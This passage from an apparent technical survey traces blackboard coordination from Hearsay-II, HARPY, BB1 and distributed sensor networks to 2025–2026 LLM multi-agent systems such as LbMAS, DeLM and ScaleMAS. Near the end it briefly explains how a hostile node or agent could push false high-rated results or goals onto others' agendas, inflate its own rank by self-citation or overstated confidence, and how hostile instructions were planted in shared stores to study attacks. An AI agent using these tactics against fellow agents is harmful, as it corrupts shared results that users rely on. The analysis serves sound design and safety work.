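After finding a complete sentence, Hearsay-II kept looking for a better one, as it did after finding the sentence about Feigenbaum and Feldman. STOP used the ratings of the words available for the rest of the recording to check whether each unfinished phrase could still rate higher than the sentence already found, and dropped the phrases that could not.

The search ended when no phrase worth extending remained, or when the system reached its time or memory limit. The researchers set these limits from earlier runs on sentences of similar length, with the same vocabulary and grammar. If the system had found any complete sentences by then, it chose the highest-rated one. Otherwise it selected several highly rated fragments, favouring long ones that overlapped little, and a program called SEMANT tried to combine them into one consistent request.

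These rules did not guarantee that the chosen sentence was the best one the system could have found. HWIM had a scheduling method that did guarantee this for its first complete sentence. The guarantee depended on HWIM's word matcher never rating a word predicted later above the best word it had found in that part of the recording on its first pass. Hearsay-II's scheduler had no such information about its knowledge sources.

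The guarantee could also make the search longer, since ruling out every higher-rated answer may require exploring many more alternatives. It ensured only that HWIM would find the sentence with the highest rating, even if that sentence was wrong.

### The same task without a blackboard

HARPY, the Carnegie Mellon system without a blackboard, also had no queue of competing actions. Its designers built its network of possible sentences before it received any speech. A program turned the grammar into a network of words, replaced each word with a network of its possible pronunciations, and applied rules for how sounds change where words meet. The finished network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours of computer time to build.

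To interpret a recording, HARPY went through the sound segments from left to right and kept a score for each remaining path through the network. After each segment, it discarded the paths whose scores were more than a fixed amount worse than the best. This method, called beam search, keeps many paths where the sound is ambiguous and few where one path scores clearly better than the rest, so HARPY also adjusted its amount of computation to the difficulty of the speech. It typically compared only about 3 percent of the nodes with the sound.

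Erman and colleagues give these results for the two systems in September 1976:

| | HARPY | Hearsay-II |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | 184, from five speakers | 22, from one speaker |
| Semantic errors | 5 percent | 9 percent |
| Computation per second of speech | 28 million instructions | 85 million instructions |

They consider the results directly comparable because both systems had the same task and test data, although the numbers of sentences and speakers differ. An error rate of 9 percent on 22 sentences is two mistakes, so the difference in accuracy is uncertain. The difference in computation is more convincing, even though simple changes later reduced Hearsay-II's figure to about 60 million. HARPY was the only system in the research programme that clearly met the original targets.

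This is a serious objection to opportunistic scheduling. Hearsay-II's designers had used speech understanding to argue for flexible control, but HARPY handled it faster and at least as well with a simple, fixed search procedure. Hearsay-II itself used the same technique in its word matcher, WIZARD, which was in effect a small HARPY with a separate network for each word.

Erman and colleagues reply that HARPY suited a language with a simple and highly restricted grammar. All its knowledge had to fit into one network, and they expected this to become difficult, and the network to become very large, as tasks required more complex kinds of knowledge. But HARPY's designers had already managed to include the rules for word boundaries and the expected length of each sound, so it was unclear how much more the network could hold.

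The comparison did not test this prediction. Hearsay-II's semantic errors rose to 26 percent when the grammar allowed more words at each point. There is no matching figure for HARPY, so the result cannot show which system would have performed better with a harder language.

The reply is better supported for development. Hearsay-II's researchers built about 40 knowledge sources over three years, and could add or replace one without changing the scheduler, which ranked new knowledge sources the same way as old ones. HARPY's designers settled on a structure earlier, which gave them more time to tune it, but this helped only because the structure turned out to be good.

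Erman and colleagues accept that flexibility requires extra processing time, since the system has to evaluate its options before each step. They think the extra time is justified when nobody has an adequate procedure for the task. Once someone finds one, they write, it may be better to compile it and run it directly, and a system like Hearsay-II may no longer be needed.

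## Later designs that reasoned about control and doubted outside results

Hearsay-II's researchers chose the scheduler's settings by watching training runs, and the blackboard held no record of why one action had run before another. Two later designs, Hearsay-III and BB1, treated the choice of the next action as a problem that knowledge sources could work on together. During the same years, other researchers divided one task among several blackboards that exchanged results, and had to decide how much weight results from one blackboard should carry on another.

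### Hearsay-III's second blackboard

In the 1980 paper *HEARSAY-III*, Balzer, Erman and colleagues argue that scheduling is itself complex enough to need the blackboard approach. Their system was a general framework to which a programmer added the knowledge for a particular task.

Hearsay-III had two blackboards. The domain blackboard held partial solutions to the task, as in Hearsay-II. The scheduling blackboard held the waiting actions, each as an entry of its own called an activation record. A waiting action went through these steps:

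1. A change on the domain blackboard matches the trigger of a knowledge source. Hearsay-III creates an activation record with everything needed to run the action later, and code attached to that knowledge source determines where on the scheduling blackboard the record goes.
2. The new record can trigger scheduling knowledge sources. One might give the record a priority, while another might post a pointer to the highest-rated entry on the domain blackboard.
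3. A small program called the base scheduler selects a record and runs the action to completion.

The knowledge sources that do the scheduling must themselves be scheduled, which could lead to an endless stack of schedulers. The base scheduler ends the stack. Balzer and colleagues intended it to be very simple, since the scheduling knowledge sources would already have done the hard part. If those sources had arranged the records in a queue, for example, the base scheduler would only have to run the first one and repeat until the queue was empty.

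Hearsay-III separated knowledge of which moves are possible from knowledge of which are worth making. A programmer could write the rules of a task first and work on the search strategy later, without changing the rules. By 1980 the team had tested Hearsay-III only on two small puzzles, one in arithmetic and one in code-breaking, and had begun three larger applications. Early experience with those suggested that the separation did help people write down expert knowledge quickly, but that scheduling was still "a difficult issue". Programmers could store scheduling knowledge in Hearsay-III, but someone still had to work out what that knowledge was.

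### Taking a decision back

Hearsay-III also had better ways to handle decisions that might prove wrong. One was the choice set, an entry that represented an open decision and listed the alternatives.

Balzer and colleagues take an example from SAFE, a program that turned informal descriptions of software into formal specifications. One input sentence is an instruction to acknowledge a message and pass it on, but it leaves open whether this should happen in parallel or in sequence with a structure already in the specification. Either reading would occupy the same position in the specification, so a choice set can hold that position while other knowledge sources build larger structures around it. Later, one of them selects an alternative to replace the choice set.

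The selection can be permanent or made in a new context, which is a version of the blackboard that inherits everything from its parent and adds its own changes. Contexts form a tree, and changes in one branch do not appear in its siblings.

Contexts also help when alternative readings belong in different places. Another of SAFE's sentences describes what happens "after receiving the message", which could be a standing rule for whenever a message arrives or a step in a procedure that SAFE has already built. The knowledge sources put the two readings in sibling contexts and pursue each separately.

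The entries built on each reading are all in its own branch, so if one reading fails, the system can go back to the other without searching for those entries. To avoid repeating work, a knowledge source runs in the most general context where its trigger matches. A conclusion that depends only on shared entries therefore goes into the parent, and both branches inherit it.

A context could also become "poisoned" when an action broke one of the system's constraints, for instance by trying to combine two conflicting entries. A knowledge source could deliberately poison a context when it found a violation of the task's own rules. Ordinary actions could no longer run in a poisoned context, and those already waiting stayed on hold while knowledge sources called poison handlers diagnosed the problem and tried to correct it.

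This is an early form of quarantine. It stops work on a contradiction before more entries depend on it, but it works only for errors that break a constraint. The wrong word REDDY in the earlier speech example broke none, so poisoning would not have stopped an error like that. A faulty knowledge source could also have poisoned a good context and held up work there.

### BB1 puts the strategy on the board

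Hearsay-III left programmers to decide how to organize the scheduling blackboard. Barbara Hayes-Roth (1985), in *A Blackboard Architecture for Control*, gave it a definite structure. In her system, BB1, the control blackboard had levels that ran from the overall problem down to the single action chosen in each cycle. Three kinds of decision guided the choice:

- A strategy is a general plan for solving the problem.
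- A focus is a temporary preference for certain actions, usually to carry out one stage of a strategy.
- A policy is a longer-lasting preference, such as one for reliable knowledge sources.

Control knowledge sources posted their decisions as entries. Each entry described the actions to favour and included a weight, a reason and the name of the knowledge source that created it.

As an invented example, suppose BB1 is planning a day of errands. The control blackboard holds a focus, "place important errands first", with a weight of 3, and a policy, "prefer planning steps that need little computation", with a weight of 1. Two actions are waiting:

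| Waiting action | Importance (× 3) | Little computation (× 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the visit to the pharmacy | 90 | 40 | 310 |
| Place the visit to the florist | 30 | 100 | 190 |

One cycle then runs as follows:

1. BB1 compares the latest changes on both blackboards with the triggers of all the knowledge sources. It adds any newly triggered actions to the agenda and checks which waiting actions are ready to run.
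2. It rates each of those actions against the focus and policy currently in force, which produces the totals in the table.
3. It records the pharmacy action on the control blackboard as the chosen one, then runs it. The visit goes into the plan, and this change starts the next cycle.

Suppose the pharmacy was the last important errand. Adding it to the plan triggers a control knowledge source, whose action joins the same agenda as the ordinary actions. When that action runs, it closes the old focus and posts a new one with the same weight, "prefer errands close to the route". The florist is next door to the pharmacy and scores 95 for closeness, so its total rises to 385. A library across town that scores 10 for closeness and 100 for needing little computation gets only 130.

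BB1 could make this change of plan without a programmer altering the scheduler. Control actions also competed with ordinary actions for the same turns, so BB1 could postpone reviewing its strategy while more urgent work was waiting.

The other benefit was that people could inspect the reasons for an action. For example, the control blackboard holds the reasons BB1 placed the florist before the library: the ratings, the focus behind them and the strategy that the focus served. Hearsay-II's scheduler could have given only a priority and the formula that produced it. The recorded reasons show which rule favoured an action, so a programmer can find a bad rule and correct it. They don't show that the rule was good, because BB1 would have recorded the reasons for a foolish strategy in the same way.

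Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, added goal-directed reasoning, which works back from a needed result to the actions that could produce it. They demonstrated this in PROTEAN, a BB1 program that worked out the three-dimensional structure of proteins from laboratory measurements.

### When control reasoning pays for itself

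BB1 spent time on control that could have gone to the task. Control actions took up turns, and a new focus could mean rating the whole agenda again. The extra work is worthwhile when

number of task actions avoided × time per action > total time spent on control

A control strategy that chooses actions well shortens a run only if its reasoning takes less time than the actions it avoids. Suppose a run needs 100 actions without control reasoning and 60 with it, and the reasoning adds 1.5 seconds to each of the 60, or 90 seconds in total. If each action takes five seconds, avoiding 40 of them saves 200 seconds, and the run finishes 110 seconds sooner. If each action takes one second, avoiding 40 saves only 40 seconds, and the run finishes 50 seconds later.

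Garvey, Cornelius and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Computational Costs Versus Benefits of Control Reasoning*, measured the trade-off in PROTEAN. They varied its control knowledge and compared total problem-solving times and their components. They concluded that control reasoning was useful there. This answers the suspicion that BB1's overhead would always cancel out its benefits, but the result covers only one program and, as the arithmetic above shows, may not carry over to a task with quick, simple actions.

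At the 1987 workshop in Seattle, a panel that Hayes-Roth moderated discussed the time that control takes in real-time systems, where a good decision may arrive too late to use. The panel also discussed control on parallel computers, which run several actions at once. By 1991, researchers at the University of Massachusetts had extended BB1's approach by letting a running system change not just its rating rules but also, for example, the filters in its control loop.

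### Hearsay-II on three nodes

With a single blackboard, a network of sensors spread over a wide area must send all its raw readings to one central computer. This takes a lot of communication, and the whole network stops if that computer fails. The alternative is to give each location its own node, a computer with its own blackboard and knowledge sources, and have the nodes exchange selected results.

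*Functionally Accurate, Cooperative Distributed Systems* (Lesser and Corkill, 1981) describes a network in which each node starts work with the data it has and sends out tentative results, some of them wrong. Other nodes combine these results with their own. The network as a whole should reach an acceptable answer even though no node ever has a complete or fully correct view. Conventional distributed programs, by contrast, try to ensure that each computer has complete and consistent data before it acts.

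In Hearsay-II, unreliable programs corrected each other's guesses on one blackboard. In *Distributed Interpretation*, Lesser and Erman (1980) tested whether this would still work across several blackboards, using speech as a stand-in for a sensor network. Three nodes, each a Hearsay-II system, worked on different parts of the same utterance. They exchanged only a few high-level hypotheses, and each node decided for itself what to work on and what to send (Corkill and Lesser, 1984, *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network*).

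Lesser and Erman also simulated a faulty communication channel by discarding some messages. Performance declined gradually, since the nodes could often make up for a missing result with other evidence. Corkill and Lesser later cited this network, along with others for monitoring vehicles and controlling traffic lights, as evidence that nodes could work together with less communication and less waiting for one another, and that such networks were more robust.

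But the experiments also showed that nodes wasted effort. A node that had found a good interpretation of its own portion had no way to move on to a new problem, so it kept producing worse alternatives.

The other failure began with a node whose data was so noisy that it could not have found the right answer alone. Such a node often produced a wrong interpretation quickly and sent it to other nodes. Nodes with better data then spent time on it. Corkill and Lesser call this "distraction", and they note that poor coordination reduced performance even in a network this small. They expected coordination to matter much more with tens or hundreds of nodes.

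### How a wrong result takes over a node's agenda

Outside messages could distract a node because Hearsay-II's scheduler preferred long, highly rated hypotheses at high levels. The nodes sent each other high-level hypotheses, so such a message was likely to rank well on arrival. The receiving node also had little to check it against, because the sounds and syllables behind the hypothesis were on the sender's blackboard.

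The simplified formula from the earlier scheduling example shows the effect:

desirability = expected value × (expected value ÷ current state)

In this invented case, a node's best hypothesis for part of the recording has a value of 50. An action that would improve on it has an expected value of 60, so its desirability is 60 × 60 ÷ 50, or 72. Then another node sends a wrong phrase with a value of 80.

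| | Before the phrase arrives | Phrase taken at full value (80) | Phrase discounted by half (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Continue the node's own work | 72 | 45 | 72 |
| Extend the outside phrase | – | 88.2 | 35.3 |

Taken at full value, the phrase creates an attractive new action, with an expected value of 84, and makes the node's own work look less useful, because a better hypothesis seems to cover that part of the recording already. The node then puts aside a sound line of work for a false one, without any new evidence against the sound one.

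The false phrase can delay a node even if the node never adopts it in its final answer. Hearsay-II's rule for stalled searches would eventually give the node's own work another turn, but only after the node had spent time trying to extend the phrase.

Discounting the outside phrase by half prevents this, but it would be the wrong choice if the phrase were correct, especially if the receiving node had the noisy data. That node would keep working on its own poor guesses while a better answer sat low on its agenda. A node that ignored the others entirely could not be distracted by them, but it would gain nothing from the network and still have no way to learn that it should move on to a new problem.

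### Tracking vehicles with adjustable trust

Researchers therefore needed a way to vary how much a node relied on the others and measure the effects. Lesser and Corkill built a testbed for this and described it in *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (1983). It simulated a network of nodes that used sounds picked up by sensors to identify and track vehicles crossing a two-dimensional area. The blackboard levels ran from individual signals to groups of related signals, then single vehicles, and finally patterns of several vehicles moving together.

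The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew the right answer. The testbed kept the answer on a separate blackboard that the nodes could not use in their reasoning. This let the researchers tell when a node was pursuing a false track and simulate knowledge sources of any chosen accuracy.

Nodes in the testbed could send each other goals as well as hypotheses. For example, a node that had followed a vehicle to the edge of its area might ask its neighbour to look for the vehicle on the other side. Such a request could give useful work to a neighbour that had finished its own. It was also another way to distract a node, since a request based on a false track would send the neighbour looking for a vehicle that wasn't there.

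Corkill and Lesser describe a planner in each node that chose what to work on by weighing the node's assigned role, goals received from other nodes, and goals from the node's own processing. The researchers could change the priority of each. Outside direction helps the nodes work on the same problem together, while self-direction lets a node respond to new data without waiting for messages.

A node's role was a set of entries on another special store, the "organizational blackboard". These entries specified how important it was for the node to do two things:

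- produce hypotheses at particular levels, times and places, and about particular kinds of vehicle
- send hypotheses and goals to particular nodes, or accept them from particular nodes, again for particular levels, times and places

The researchers could set a node to favour a neighbour's reports about vehicles near the two nodes' shared border and give little weight to its other reports. These settings resemble the access rules of modern shared stores, although their purpose was to save effort.

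Changing the entries could also turn a network of equals into a hierarchy, in which "worker" nodes interpret local data and an "integrating" node combines their results. Each worker still decided its own detailed activities. Corkill and Lesser rejected a single controller for the entire network because its failure would disable the whole network, and because planning every node's activities centrally would use more computation and communication than it saved.

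They also sought a division of work that was good enough, rather than the best possible. A policy qualified if at least one node covered each part of the problem, the nodes could combine their results into a whole, and all this stayed within the network's limits on computing and communication. They borrowed a comparison from the organizational theorists March and Simon, who distinguished searching a haystack for the sharpest needle from searching it for one sharp enough to sew with.

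A fixed organization can stop suiting the task, for instance when one node has too much data and its neighbours have little. Corkill and Lesser proposed that the network detect when its effectiveness falls, evaluate other structures and account for the resources needed to switch. They also planned a component to diagnose faults, including bad settings and broken hardware. In 1984 these were research goals, as were systematic comparisons of different organizations.

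### What adjustable weights could not settle

A weight attached to a sender or a region reflects how useful its results tend to be, so it cannot identify an occasional wrong result from a node that is usually right. That requires evidence about the particular hypothesis, and the nodes had reduced communication by not sending most of that evidence. They could request more of it, but each request would add back some of the communication they had avoided.

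Nodes can also agree on a false track because one received it from another and extended it, much as in the earlier database outage example. Within one Hearsay-II blackboard, links would reveal this, but messages between nodes do not automatically include those links.

Control remained a research problem for years afterwards. The University of Massachusetts describes Carver and Lesser's 1994 paper, *The Evolution of Blackboard Control Architectures*, as a survey of the main control issues and several alternative schemes. Those schemes made different trade-offs. Hearsay-II's scheduler needed little computation but was hard to redirect. BB1 could change its strategy and explain it, but this took extra computation. In the vehicle testbed, a node could take direction from others, but its performance then depended partly on how good their requests were.

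All these designs assumed honest contributors. Hearsay-III's poison handlers dealt with contradictions, and the vehicle testbed dealt with noisy sensors and inaccurate knowledge sources. Corkill and Lesser wanted coordination to tolerate wrong information, but they don't include lying nodes among its causes, which they list as delay, the resources needed to obtain and process information, and errors in communication and hardware.

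Researchers in distributed problem solving drew this boundary deliberately. They studied cooperation among systems that were entirely willing to help each other, and they associated access control and protection with ordinary distributed computing, where machines serve users with conflicting interests. Assuming such willingness was reasonable for a network that one team had built for one task.

A node with bad data caused the distraction in the three-node experiment by accident, when it sent a quick, confident and wrong answer. A hostile node could have sent such answers on purpose, choosing the level, length and rating that would put them at the top of another node's agenda. If the receiving node gave high priority to outside goals, the attacker could also have directed its work by sending it goals. But the attacker could only have chosen among tasks that the node's programmers had already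 written, because a goal specified a kind of hypothesis to look for and could not add a new kind of action.

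## How LLM agents coordinate through a blackboard

An LLM agent can read almost anything another agent writes, so designers can give agents a shared store without first agreeing on levels, labels or rating scales. Designers still have to decide what agents write, who may write, who chooses the next agent, what each agent reads, and when the work stops. Four systems from 2025 and 2026 differ in these choices, and each omits part of the classical design.

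### LbMAS: a language model as the scheduler

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, follow the classical outline most closely. Their system, LbMAS, answers exam-style questions in rounds:

1. A model reads the question and invents several experts suited to it. They join five standing agents: a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner and a decider.
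2. A control unit, which is also a language model, reads the question, the board and a short description of each agent. It then picks the agents for this round.
3. Each chosen agent receives the whole board in its prompt and adds a message. The agents have no other memory.
4. The rounds continue until the decider gives an answer. If four rounds pass without one, every agent proposes an answer and LbMAS takes the one most similar to the rest.

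The critic points out errors, and the conflict-resolver names agents whose messages contradict each other so that those agents can discuss the contradiction in a private part of the board. The cleaner deletes messages that it considers useless or redundant, which leaves the agents less to read but could remove the only correct message. Hearsay-II, by contrast, kept every hypothesis.

Han and Zhang tested LbMAS on six sets of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, where it averaged 81.7 percent. ChatEval, the best rival group of agents, averaged 80.6 percent, and a single Qwen model told to reason step by step averaged 80.1 percent.

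Qwen alone even beat LbMAS on MATH, a set of 500 mathematics problems, scoring 76.4 percent to LbMAS's 72.8. In that run, LbMAS assigned each agent either Qwen or Llama at random, and Llama was weaker at mathematics. LbMAS scored 78.6 percent when every agent used Qwen and 58.4 percent when every agent used Llama. The choice of model therefore affected the score on this test far more than the blackboard did.

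The control unit mainly reduced cost. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word. When Han and Zhang removed the control unit and let each agent decide whether to respond, token use on MATH rose from 4.7 million to 13.9 million. Accuracy changed by about half a point or less on each of the three question sets they checked. Removing the scheduler's ordering in Hearsay-II had hurt accuracy much more. LbMAS may depend less on its control unit because its agents can judge whether they have something to add, and because four rounds leave little time to pursue a bad lead.

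### Helpers that volunteer

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a blackboard to find data. The system has to answer questions from a "data lake", a large collection of loosely organized files, without being told which files are relevant.

A model first sorts the files into groups by name. Each group gets its own file agent, which studies the files in advance, and a separate agent can search the web. The main agent then has up to ten actions to plan, reason, run code, ask for help or answer.

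The main agent asks for help by posting a request on the blackboard without naming a recipient. Each helper decides whether it can contribute. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, and together they identified every file needed to answer the question.

The helpers post their replies to a second board that only the main agent can read. Salemi and colleagues separated the boards to stop helpers from influencing one another. A helper that misunderstands a file can still mislead the main agent, but not the other helpers. The drawback is that helpers can't build on each other's findings, which was the main purpose of the blackboard in Hearsay-II, so the main agent has to combine everything itself.

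The researchers compared this with three alternatives on three benchmarks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, the average success rates were:

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Put all the files in the prompt | 7.7 percent |
| Retrieve the five files that best match the question | 18.5 percent |
| Main agent assigns work to helpers by name | 24.0 percent |
| Main agent posts requests and helpers volunteer | 28.5 percent |

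The blackboard version also had the best average with each of the three other models tested. On the largest collection, 1,556 astronomy files, Gemini's success rate was 18.0 percent with the blackboard, up from 8.5 percent when the main agent assigned the work. This fits the argument for letting helpers volunteer, since a main agent is less likely to know which helper to ask when there are many files.

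On a sample of 50 questions, using the blackboard cost 1.8 times as much as assigning work by name but took about the same time. Salemi and colleagues credit the better results to the helpers' freedom to choose. But a posted request also reaches every helper, not just those the main agent would name. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement would remain if the main agent asked more helpers.

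### Coding agents without a controller

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, object that both of these systems still depend on a controlling agent. While that agent waits for the others, it does nothing useful, and it may leave out details when it passes results on. Their own system, DeLM, has a shared log and a task queue but no controller. Several agents work on the same programming task, each with its own copy of the files:

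1. The first agent reserves part of the work and posts other parts in the queue. After that, any agent can add tasks.
2. An agent claims an open task. No other agent can claim it, and each agent can have only one unfinished claim.
3. As soon as the agent has something useful, it adds a short entry to the log. A FACT entry records a finding and a FAIL entry records an approach that did not work. Both have fields for the evidence and for the conditions where the entry applies, and an agent can attach files.
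4. Other agents see the entries added since they last looked. They can inspect the attached files and copy them into their own work.
5. No one can edit an entry. An agent that finds a defect in a shared result posts a FAIL entry describing when the defect occurs, and a correction follows as a new entry or a repair task.
6. Each agent submits its own complete solution, after checking the log for unresolved failures that affect it.

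In one run, two agents began adjusting the same measurements of an optical device. One saw the other's claim in the log, stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design. Agents also returned for corrections. In 80 percent of 720 agent runs, an agent that had copied a shared file later copied a revised version.

Mao and colleagues compared DeLM with Codex and Claude Code, commercial tools that run a coding agent. They tested each tool alone and with "subagents", extra agents that the main one starts and instructs. These are the results with the model Claude Opus 5.5 on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal:

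| Setup | Tasks solved | Average time | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 81.7 percent | 131 minutes | $20.31 |
| Claude Code with subagents | 80.0 percent | 139 minutes | $30.88 |
| DeLM, two agents | 93.3 percent | 65 minutes | $17.91 |
| DeLM, four agents | 89.2 percent | 53 minutes | $29.98 |

With GPT-6 Astra, two DeLM agents solved 85.0 percent of tasks and Codex solved 71.7 percent, but DeLM cost about 50 percent more. Scores with this model varied by more than ten points between runs, so the size of DeLM's lead is uncertain. On ten long software-engineering tasks from another benchmark, two DeLM agents using the cheap model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 88.3 percent at $0.33 per task. Codex with GPT-6 Astra achieved the same score at $9.40 per task.

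To see which parts of DeLM mattered, the researchers also tried delaying publication until a task was complete, hiding what the other agents were doing, and replacing the log with direct messages. Each change made two agents about as slow as one. But accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points, while DeLM's full advantage over a single agent was 12 to 13 points. The tests therefore explain the gain in speed much better than the gain in accuracy.

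Four agents were faster than two but solved slightly fewer tasks on Terminal-Bench. Mao and colleagues explain that with four agents, each builds less of its solution itself, so a defect in one shared result can affect several submissions. DeLM's posting rules add to this risk. They tell agents to publish a result without running new checks first if it could unblock another agent, and they leave verification to whichever agent uses the result.

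### Who selects what an agent reads

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should put coordination in the "substrate" rather than in the agents' roles and instructions. The substrate is the shared store together with its operations and the fixed rules that connect them. In their view, a shared store alone will not let a group of agents grow.

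The argument depends on who selects the text that enters an agent's context window. In a messaging system, the sender selects it. On a blackboard that every agent reads in full, each writer in effect sends its entry to everyone. If 100 agents each post ten entries, each agent has 1,000 entries to read, many of them irrelevant or wrong. Classical programs could scan a growing board with little computation, but a language model has a limited context window and can lose track of what matters in a long text.

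In ScaleMAS, each agent requests the messages it needs. An agent publishes a message that states the work it did, the result, a short rationale and references to the earlier messages it used. Other agents can search by content or open a message by its address, and either operation returns at most eight messages. The software rejects a message if it refers to one that does not exist or if its rationale does not mention every message it refers to.

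ScaleMAS ranks search results by how well their words match the query and how often later messages cite them:

score = citation weight + (word match ÷ best word match in the store)

A new message has a citation weight of 0. Each message that cites it moves the weight 30 percent of the way towards 1, and all weights shrink by 2 percent at every step. Suppose a new message matches a query best and so scores 1. An older message matches only 60 percent as well, but two recent messages cite it, which raised its weight to 0.3 and then to 0.51. Its score is 0.6 + 0.51 = 1.11, so it ranks first.

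Qi and colleagues tested groups of up to 128 agents built on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. In one test, the agents looked for 20 contradictions that the researchers had planted in software manuals. A single agent found 4 percent of them, 16 agents found 29 percent, and 128 found 51 percent. DeLM and a system where agents read all of each other's messages never found more than 7 percent at any group size.

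On a web-research benchmark, eight ScaleMAS agents answered 60 percent of questions correctly, compared with 26 percent for 16 DeLM agents that used a similar number of tokens. DeLM's own results are compatible with this, since they came from two to four agents with much stronger models and logs averaging under 15,000 tokens. Reading every entry seems workable for a small group but harmful once the group is large.

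Removing citations from the ranking lowered the score of eight agents on the web-research questions from 60 to 41 percent, about the same as when matching messages appeared in random order. Another test separated the benefit of sharing work from the benefit of taking notes. Four agents scored 38 percent with no store, 47 percent when each could read only its own notes, and 55 percent when they could read each other's.

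A citation shows that an agent used a message, but not that the message is true. In one run, agents disagreed over which of two names answered a question. Messages with the right name gained weight because one agent cited another's work and an agent cited its own. Four agents that had held the wrong name then searched the store and switched. In smaller groups of two and four, every agent gave the wrong name. Weighting messages by citations would have promoted the wrong name if agents had cited it first. Because self-citations count, an agent can also raise the rank of its own messages.

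Agents also have little information for judging the messages they read. ScaleMAS hides each message's author and citation weight, and its prompt describes the store as the agent's own "record of the work". An agent therefore can't learn to discount messages from another agent that is often wrong.

### The classical parts that are missing

The table compares the four systems with Hearsay-II.

| System | What entries contain | Who writes | Who chooses the next step | What a contributor reads | When work stops |
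|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | Typed hypotheses with ratings and links | Knowledge sources | Scheduler, by calculated priority | Entries relevant to its trigger | Nothing promising remains, or a limit |
| LbMAS | Free text | Chosen agents; the cleaner can delete | A language model | The whole board | The decider answers, or four rounds pass |
| Data-discovery blackboard | Free-text requests, with replies kept apart | Main agent asks, helpers reply | Main agent, then volunteers | Helpers read requests, the main agent reads replies | The main agent answers, or ten actions pass |
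| DeLM | Labelled notes with evidence, files and tasks | Every agent | Each agent, by claiming tasks | New notes, and files on request | Each agent submits a solution |
| ScaleMAS | Free text with references | Every agent | Each agent | Up to eight messages at a time | Each agent submits, or a limit |

**Triggers.** Unlike Hearsay-II's blackboard, an ordinary shared file doesn't trigger anything when it changes, so an agent waiting for an update has to keep checking, and each check requires a model call. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) restores triggers by giving each task fields with exact values, such as topic and status, as well as free text. An agent can watch a task and stop running until someone updates it.

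When an event happens outside the group, such as a data-processing job finishing, a language model reads the waiting tasks and decides which ones the event concerns. In a simulation, the model missed 9 of the 250 tasks it should have updated and never updated a wrong one, while keyword matching missed 132. Exact fields can still hold false information. Three of 16 real delegations failed, and the board listed all three as "done".

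Free text lets agents share ideas that no designer anticipated, but software cannot easily check it or calculate with it. Mao and colleagues found that DeLM's notes were unreliable for exact counting and filtering. Some designers keep a fixed format. *Towards Faithful Sentimental Image Captioning via Evidence-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes SEA-Cap, an image-captioning system that requires typed messages and has each agent read only the fields it needs. *AISAC* (2025) describes an assistant for scientists that divides its blackboard by user, task and named slot. The assistant also keeps a separate log that agents can add to but not rewrite, so a change on the board does not erase the history.

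Some systems called blackboards lack opportunistic control, in which the contents of the board determine which agent acts next. *AgentsCAD* (2026) describes agents that prepare parts for 3D printing. They read and write a shared store in a fixed order, although they can skip the later stages if the first finds no problem. A fixed order suits a task whose steps are known. Hearsay-II's lower levels also ran in a fixed order.

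**A stated priority.** The control unit in LbMAS may choose well, but its choice comes from a model's reading of the board, with no formula that a designer can inspect or adjust. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ARIADNE*, criticize other LLM blackboards for lacking a way to divide effort among competing ideas. Their system writes programs for coding contests and has separate boards for the problem, possible strategies, counterexamples and repairs. It scores each draft mainly by running tests, then uses those scores to decide which branch of the search to continue:

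priority = average score + C × √(ln(visits to the parent + 1) ÷ visits to this branch)

The number C sets how much the system favours branches it has rarely tried. In an invented example, suppose C is 0.2, one branch averages 0.6 after 20 visits, another averages 0.5 after two, and their parent has had 22 visits. The two branches' priorities are then about 0.68 and 0.75, so the less-explored branch is more likely to get the next turn. Hearsay-II's bonus for stalled areas served a similar purpose. In one contest of 13 problems, ARIADNE solved three at the first attempt and the best rival system solved one.

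**Ratings and evidence.** ARIADNE can rate its drafts because a computer can run them. Most entries on LLM blackboards can't be tested this way, and neither LbMAS nor the data-discovery system requires a rating or a link to evidence. DeLM has a field for evidence but no rating, and ScaleMAS has references and a measure of use.

The example code in Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a simpler rule. Each entry records its author, the time and a confidence value, and when two entries conflict, the one with the higher confidence wins. The code has nothing like HWIM's calibration, so an agent can win a conflict by overstating its confidence. The value also defaults to 1.0, so an agent that doesn't report its confidence beats one that reports 0.9.

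### What the benchmarks tested

A shared store can help agents find data, divide programming work and reuse each other's discoveries, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from coordination. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) repeats a warning from Ao and colleagues that most comparisons of coordination methods also change how much information the agents can use. The study compared five arrangements of agents with the same model, tools and prompt template on 100 forecasting questions, and found no statistically reliable difference between any two. It did not test the four systems above, but its result is a reason for caution about small gains such as LbMAS's one-point lead over ChatEval.

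The scoring also hides some kinds of error. On three of its four benchmarks, ScaleMAS gets credit if any agent in the group produces a correct answer, even if all the others are wrong. The contradiction test does not penalize false reports. Qi and colleagues chose these measures to study what a group can find, and they treat choosing a final answer as a separate problem, which also has to be solved for a user who receives only one answer.

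The four teams tested safety even less. Han and Zhang give examples of the cleaner and conflict-resolver at work, but no figures for how many errors the critic caught or how many useful messages the cleaner deleted. None of the teams planted false entries or hostile instructions in the shared store, although Terrarium did this to study attacks. The closest experiment was on ScaleMAS, where one agent failed at every step and the group did about as well as its healthy members would have done without it. But the failing agent published nothing, whereas a mistaken or hijacked agent would keep adding messages for others to find and cite.

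## How honest errors spread through a shared store

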